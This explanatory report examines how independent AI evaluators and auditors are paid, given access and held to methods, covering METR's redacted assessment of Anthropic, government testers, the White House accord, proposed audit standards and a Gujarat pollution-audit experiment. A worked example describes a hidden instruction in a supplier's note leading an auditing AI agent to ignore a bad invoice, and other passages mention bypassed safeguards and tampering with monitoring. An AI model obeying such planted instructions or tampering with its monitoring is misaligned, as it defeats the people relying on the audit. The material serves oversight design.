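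In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. A bank can't remove its supervisor, who works for the government, but Anthropic decides whether METR has access. Gyges also points to METR's small staff, its free tokens, and its social ties to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed those ties, and it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees.

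The comparison with bank supervisors fails for the reason Gyges gives, but some of the other objections are weaker. Gyges suspects that a $10 million grant reached METR indirectly from funders who have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof of an understanding between them. Nearly every financial auditor also accepts a fee from the company it audits, which is a closer tie than a donor's shareholding. The social ties are more troubling because of the familiarity threat, the risk that auditors become too sympathetic to people they know well, and a conflict policy can't do much about friendships.

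METR's published work is some evidence that it can resist these pressures. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR then published both its original review and a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Other evaluators could copy this simple safeguard, which lets a company correct errors without hiding what the evaluator first thought. However, nobody can tell whether METR would have been harsher if it hadn't needed Anthropic to invite it back.

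### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's next major assessment tested these arrangements on the more sensitive question of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own AI development. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff.

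According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside Anthropic. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

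METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

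Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR opens the report by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

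| Arrangement | What the developer may do before publication | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published contract terms, 2025 | Approve or refuse the evaluator's publication | The published terms require no disclosure |
| METR's project with four developers, early 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the project silently | METR mentions a redaction if it judges the material highly relevant |
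| METR's assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them |

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help rivals do the same, and a faster AI race is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

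The missing evidence matters because the published figures alone could reasonably support an estimate of either 1.4 or 2. METR's estimate from the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Readers can't examine most of the other evidence that led METR to favor 2. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the headline conclusion represents the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

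METR's conclusion still led many observers to expect self-improving AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also regrets the redactions. These observers may well be right to trust METR, but they are relying on its judgment of evidence they can't fully see. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for "auditing" in the usual sense, since it has no settled methods and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Financial auditors can keep a client's records private because other accountants would apply familiar rules to them. Two competent evaluators could disagree about Anthropic's evidence, so a second opinion would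 be very valuable. Anthropic could show the same material to another evaluator or a government institute without publishing it, or agree to release it after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

The assessment also shows that access can be useful despite redactions. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

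Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it made a borderline estimate sound like a clear negative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. On November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

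No outsider could have compared the two versions without Anthropic's permission. To its credit, Anthropic evidently also chose not to redact the private wording that made its public statement look too confident. A company that wanted to hide such a discrepancy could have done so under the same contract, and METR could then have reported only that something important was missing.

### Government testers

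Government institutes avoid some of these problems because taxpayers fund them. UK AISI doesn't need developers' fees and won't lose customers if it publishes a critical report. It still needs models to test, which developers have largely supplied voluntarily.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how closely OpenAI works with the US and British institutes. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with non-public access and roughly weekly meetings with the company. The testers looked for weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them, and the testers tried again, which led to better monitoring and enforcement. This is probably the quickest way to make a product safer. It is less suited to judging whether a safeguard is adequate, because testers who spend months helping to improve it may find it harder to declare it inadequate.

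OpenAI also supplied some of the criteria. "Biological misuse" in those tests meant misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. When UK AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026, it was trying to get answers to malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's involvement doesn't seem to have made the tests easy, since they were demanding and the results were unflattering. But testers who use only the company's list of requests can't find out whether it is missing any.

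Public funding can also influence what an institute publishes, because a government may want to attract AI companies, buy their products or keep a finding secret for national security. UK AISI is also one of METR's funders and partners, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent evaluators. Even so, a public institute with guaranteed access would be a stronger check than any evaluator that depends on an invitation. UK AISI already has the expertise and mainly lacks guaranteed access.

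### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

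| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

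Each company hires its own auditor, and none of these commitments gives the government or anyone else a right to approve the choice. The companies also appear to write the standards, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls them "internal". According to the statement, the controls are meant, among other things, to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins, but a company could meet it with either strict or very loose limits.

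The deadlines also require a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. Unless the contract sets criteria, the auditor will start work without a definition of failure, and the company can write one after learning what the auditor is likely to find. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor with the right expertise and check it for conflicts of interest, so companies will be tempted to appoint one they already know.

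The dated commitments leave most of an audit's terms open. They don't define "external" or list the financial ties that would disqualify an auditor. They also don't specify which models the auditor may examine, whether it must reach a verdict, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The companies are to hire someone "to monitor model safety", which could mean continuous observation with no formal conclusion. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Congress is considering bills, including the FRONTIER Act, that would give outside evaluation a legal basis (covered in a later section).

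Anthropic named some evaluators in October, when it began giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also named the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, responded that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. She is right, although Hugging Face could gain work from the arrangement.

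Anthropic could therefore argue that it met the December deadline two months early. The accord is worded loosely enough that this might be correct, even though METR's role differs considerably from that of an auditor who tests a company against fixed standards and declares a pass or a fail. The other signatories could satisfy the same commitment with a large accounting firm, a security company or a small consultancy with one client. If the companies publish their auditors' contracts, readers can check who chose the criteria, what the auditor may see and who can edit the report. If they don't, readers will learn very little about the audit's independence from a name announced on December 31.

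## Minimum standards proposed for AI evaluators and auditors

Evaluators, researchers and government institutes have written voluntary rules that could fill many of the gaps in the White House accord. Some concern independence, including who pays the auditor, which shares its staff may own and who can edit its report. Others concern how the auditor chooses tests, runs them and reports uncertainty, and an auditor could follow either set while ignoring the other.

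### AEF-1

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations. Transluce's launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, and say the Forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also lets evaluators choose their metrics and decide what counts as success or failure.

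SecureBio helped write the standard, has adopted it and publishes how it applies each part. It asks developers for a model close to the one the public will get, and for a second version without safety filters or safety training. In its reports, it states which versions it received and whether they were enough. It charges some companies for the cost of testing, takes no payment from others, and discloses which arrangement applied. SecureBio controls the analysis and the text. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings. If anything is left out of the published version, SecureBio states in the report whether the omission affects the conclusions.

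The publication rule differs most from the arrangements in the previous section. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms let the company refuse publication altogether, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. SecureBio has published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so at least one large developer has accepted an evaluator that works this way. But an evaluator can follow the rule only if the developer signs a contract that allows it. A developer that dislikes the terms can hire an evaluator with looser ones, so AEF-1 would have more effect if developers, large customers or a law required it.

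### Independence and rigor in "Frontier AI Auditing"

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed broader rules, covering audits of a whole company as well as tests of a model. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but would also gain if audits became routine. Brundage works at AVERI, which had raised $7.5 million around the time of its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

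Under the proposal, a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the audit must disclose any they hold. This is a compromise, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. A cooling-off period would also apply to anyone moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could then act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. Signing would make the lead auditor answerable for the findings, but the subcontractor could still own shares in the company. Limiting how much of the audit a shareholder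 may perform would address the problem more directly.

The proposal also requires auditors to define the metrics and the criteria for success and, where possible, to register a protocol with the questions, metrics and pass mark before they see any results. Registration stops an auditor from running several tests and reporting only the most favorable one, as developers could do with their private variants on Chatbot Arena.

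Companies would agree not to look at, keep or train on the auditor's questions without permission. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. This would strengthen the auditor's position in negotiating access, because a company currently loses little by withholding a document.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, because a three-week audit cannot support the same conclusions as a three-year one. Their cost estimates are very rough.

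| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through queries, plus selected internal information | Deliberate concealment, or a gap between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety documents, incident records and staff in several departments | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
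| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident computing records and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

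The AAL labels would make press releases easier to interpret. An AAL-1 auditor can report finding no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, but can't say whether the company has a more dangerous system it never mentioned. Some assessments don't fit neatly into one level. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, resembles AAL-2 in its length and access, but METR answered only one question, about the pace of research. Auditors should therefore assign a level to each conclusion instead of to the company.

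The independence rules also tighten as the level rises. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and a spread of clients, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company fund the audit. The lighter rules at lower levels make financial sense, since strict ones could leave nobody willing to do a three-week test. But AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so readers depend heavily on the auditors' willingness to ask awkward questions. Publishing the contract terms, which the proposal requires only at AAL-2 and above, costs almost nothing and could apply at every level.

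### Why a cap on one client's fees is hard to meet

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors to avoid relying on one client, but they doubt that these thresholds would work with so few frontier developers.

Suppose an audit firm has *n* frontier clients that pay equal fees, and earns a share *o* of its income from other work. Each frontier client then supplies (1 − *o*)/*n* of the firm's income. To keep each client's share within a cap *c*, the firm needs to earn at least 1 − *nc* of its income from other work.

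| Frontier clients | Each client's share with no other income | Other income needed under a 15% cap | Other income needed under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 55% | 70% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord and did nothing else would exceed both caps. It would also be the only frontier auditor, so nobody could offer a second opinion. Fees differ between clients, which makes the cap even harder to meet for the largest one.

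If one client could supply at most 15% of an auditor's income, an auditor would need a total income of $6.7 million to take on a $1 million audit. Under a 10% cap, it would need $10 million. The big accounting firms would easily meet either requirement, but a new specialist with a dozen staff probably couldn't. A strict cap could therefore leave the market to the firms that declined to judge the most important duties in the EU's platform audits. A cap that started higher and fell as the market grew, with each client's share published in the meantime, would exclude fewer specialists. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors take on non-frontier AI companies as clients.

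A cap on fees would not reduce an evaluator's dependence on the company for access, and METR, which charges no fee, would meet any cap automatically. A cap would also still leave the company to choose and pay its auditor, which is why Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026 (discussed in the next section).

### When the auditor is an AI system

Rules about fees, shares and cooling-off periods apply to people and firms, but auditors increasingly hand part of their work to AI agents. An agent may share the weaknesses of the system it checks even if its owner has no ties to the audited company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. "Principal" concerns who controls the auditor. "Substrate" refers to the technical parts an AI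 system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools and safeguards. "Evidence" concerns who could have altered the records.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools and safeguards | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the system's provider controls |
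| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. A compromised auditor will approve anything, and even an honest one will approve a convincing forgery. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get a 0 if it used the audited company's model to read the company's self-reported logs. If a vendor won't reveal which model its product uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

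In the main example, an AI agent compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and deliveries and flags anything suspicious. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent follows it and ignores a bad invoice. The company's internal audit team then checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The hidden instruction will probably work on the second agent too. The team gets 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so the audit gets an overall grade of 0. An outside firm that used another vendor's model, a fixed program for matching invoices and tamper-evident records from secure hardware would get 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

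A shared model matters because it can make two agents miss the same faults. If each agent misses a fault with probability *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10% and the agents err independently, both miss only 1% of faults, so the second agent catches nine in ten of those the first missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, in which case the auditor catches only 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the share both caught and reported to 5.9%.

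A panel of *n* agents is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between them, so adding agents can never raise the panel's worth above 1/*ρ*. The protocol cites an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.44.

The 5.9% figure follows from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. Other values they tried gave between 2.0% and 15.7%. In the same model, an outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. For an in-house team with unrelated AI tools and tamper-evident records, the figure is 51.6%. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions, but laws that define independence only by ownership and payment, as New York City's hiring law does, would favor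 the outside firm.

Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade also has a flaw. That in-house team gets an overall grade of 1 and fails the protocol's provisional minimum for high-risk systems, which is 2 on every axis. Yet an audit that exactly meets the minimum catches only 45.8% of the hardest faults. Averaging the grades would be worse, because the average overstates the protection in 92% of possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Auditors should publish all three grades, as the protocol requires, and readers should treat the overall grade as a warning.

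The substrate question already applies to human evaluators who use AI tools. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, presumably for Claude models, to analyze Anthropic's data. Any part of that analysis would get a low substrate grade unless a person or an unrelated model repeated it. The risk was probably small because METR was studying a company's rate of progress, not looking for Claude's faults.

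### Rules about method and reporting

Government bodies have so far concentrated on evaluation methods. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who test language models with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results.

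In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document addresses third-party evaluators in particular. It says they should define what they are measuring before they start, keep full logs, look for models that cheat, and check a sample of an AI grader's decisions against human judgments. It also calls advance registration a best practice.

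An evaluator often has to adjust the prompts and settings before a model performs properly. If it makes these adjustments using the same questions that it later reports, the score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. A score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 5.5 on all 200. The rule therefore removes a hidden bias but makes the score less precise, which is worthwhile if the evaluator reports the margin of error. With a larger benchmark, an evaluator can reserve a smaller share for tuning.

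The guidance doesn't cover how to design new tests, interpret results or attack a model's safeguards, and it doesn't cover AI agents in any depth. Much of the work that frontier developers need outsiders for falls in these areas. The guidance also doesn't regulate who owns or pays the evaluator, so a developer's subsidiary could follow every step.

The National Fair Housing Alliance tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, concludes that choosing what to measure is the highest-stakes decision, and that a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most. People who read the raw data also found made-up answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance campaigns on housing discrimination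 and wanted the guidance to include tests for it, but its point about choosing what to measure also applies to New York City's bias audits, where a correct calculation at the median score can miss a disparity in who gets interviews.

Reporting rules come closer to covering both method and independence. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists five items that evaluators should report at minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result, and any potential conflicts of interest. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the pass mark were 80%, the model's score would be a pass, but the interval would be too wide to show whether the model meets the standard.

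*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for the same purpose. Auditors fill in six features of the method and its context, and state their justifications, limitations and assumptions. The STREAM reporting standard, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, includes a template and criteria that outsiders can use to check a report. Such templates work best when they make omissions visible. Readers who see an empty field for conflicts of interest know to ask about them, but may not notice when a well-written report without that field leaves them out.

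Official rules on independence are less advanced. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July 2026 on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators who test the riskiest general-purpose models.

### Honest auditors with faulty methods

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still report the opposite of the truth. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own work, which they had done without a client. They tested five well-known safety benchmarks on two small open models, using 200 questions from each benchmark. They edited the questions to see whether the scores responded sensibly. Scores should change little when only the wording changes, but on many benchmarks they should change when the meaning does.

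The researchers recorded seven errors in their own software. One affected CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. The software had marked the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so a model that chose the stereotype almost every time scored 0.99 and appeared to be very fair. In another case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. The researchers introduced a third error while fixing an earlier one, and found it only because they inspected the raw output.

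Li and colleagues then applied a six-point quality check to all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and none earned the top rating, "confirmatory". Three were unsuitable for the method, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. No combination could have earned the top rating, because two of the six checks were still only proposals. This was also one small case study, so it can't show how common such errors are. The 0.99 is still a good warning, because readers could not have told from the number that anything was wrong, and an accurate declaration of interests would not have helped them. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every error they find, including the figures before and after correction.

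An auditor can also do sound work but examine the wrong thing. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, in which the aircraft's control software had changed without adequate review and the pilots lacked training for the resulting errors. A medical chatbot could fail in a similar way if its underlying model gave a perfect answer about an overdose but a hospital's app cut off the message just before the emergency number.

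Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated this kind of integration as central to an AI audit. Of these, 38 (65.5%) proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only 29.3% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. These counts suggest that auditors had few tested methods to borrow, but they don't measure the quality of the audits that companies buy. The searches took place in November 2024, so they also miss two years of work. The review notes that aerospace regulators require an independent auditor, a traceable process under a recognized standard, and tests at the level where the fault could occur. AI audits often lack the traceable process and the tests, even when the auditor is independent.

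Brundage and colleagues give more examples of audits that are accurate but misleading. An auditor might approve a company's main public model without examining a riskier internal version. A company might also add a tool or loosen a filter the week after the audit. They recommend that audit conclusions expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which would be more useful to a hospital or insurer than a certificate with a date on it.

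### Fixed methods or the auditor's judgment

If every auditor uses the same method, readers can compare the results, as researchers did with 116 audits under New York City's law. But a company that knows the method can prepare for it. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. According to the UK's AISI, members of the international network have not settled how flexible report templates should be. Methods also have to suit the product, a premise of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft framework for assessing AI in real use. Giving auditors more freedom makes it harder for the company to prepare, but it also gives a friendly auditor more ways to be lenient.

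Under the international guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do. ARC Prize took a similar approach when it began publishing both a standard and an adapted score for OpenAI's models.

When an evaluation method is fixed, keeping the questions secret prevents developers from preparing their models for them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a voluntary testing program in 2026 that uses blind test data, and cautioned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few tasks. SecureBio uses held-out tasks to check for leaks, as Epoch AI does for FrontierMath. SecureBio shares its held-out tasks with nobody, while Epoch's terms let OpenAI see the held-out questions.

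Secret questions don't help detect a danger that their writers didn't anticipate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they learn more, which conflicts with their advice to register the protocol in advance. An auditor can do both by registering a core set of tests with a pass mark, adding others during the audit and labeling the additions in the report. If an added test gives a dangerous result, the auditor should follow up with new questions before the company releases the model. But a reassuring result from an added test should never overturn a failure on the registered tests, because a company that has just failed has an incentive to suggest more tests.

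## Experiments on paying auditors and disclosing conflicts of interest

Rules about audit methods make a lenient audit harder to produce, but they don't change what an auditor gains from one. Suppose reporting honestly raises the chance of losing a client by *p*, and the client's future fees are worth *V*. An auditor who misleads readers has a chance *q* of being caught, which would cost *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. An auditor who cared only about money would mislead readers whenever *p* × *V* was greater than *q* × *L*.

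For example, an honest report might make an auditor 50 percentage points more likely to lose a client worth $3 million in future fees. If outsiders catch 5% of misleading audits, and getting caught costs the auditor $10 million, then a misleading report saves the auditor an expected $1.5 million and costs an expected $500,000. The table shows how random assignment of auditors or more frequent re-checks would change these amounts.

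| Arrangement | *p* | *q* | Expected fees saved by misleading | Expected cost of getting caught | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses its auditor, few re-checks | 0.5 | 0.05 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Mislead |
| Random assignment, few re-checks | 0 | 0.05 | $0 | $0.5 million | Report honestly |
| Company chooses its auditor, more re-checks | 0.5 | 0.2 | $1.5 million | $2 million | Report honestly |
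| Random assignment, more re-checks | 0 | 0.2 | $0 | $2 million | Report honestly |

Either change alone makes the auditor $500,000 better off reporting honestly than misleading, but random assignment works better when the client is big. If the future fees were worth $6 million, the auditor would again gain by misleading despite the extra re-checks. Under random assignment, the company can't withhold those fees because it doesn't choose its auditor. However, an auditor who can't lose the client can also save money by doing very little work. The model leaves out the cost of that work and the possibility that an auditor gradually becomes biased towards the client without noticing.

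### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, but the regulator certified audit teams and re-examined their qualifications every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

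These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a package of four changes. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average plant's audit and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple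 of weeks. In the second year, the fund also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. Duflo and colleagues could then compare both groups' audit reports with independent readings of the same pollutants.

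Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system greatly reduced this but didn't stop it completely.

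| Measure | Plant chooses and pays | Random assignment, central payment and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

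About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator treated large violations much more severely than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

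Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner water and air, though they call these figures tentative. The reform did not make more plants submit audits. About 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year under either system, and under the old one the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. Missing audits are also a problem under New York City's hiring law.

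### Which parts of the package worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher flat fee and the re-checks, because every plant in the new system got all four together. The evidence is somewhat better for the accuracy bonus, which started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

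There is also tentative evidence that re-checks work. After the engineers re-checked an audit firm's work at a plant under the old system, the firm reported more accurately at other such plants, probably because its auditors realized that nobody was exempt from re-checks.

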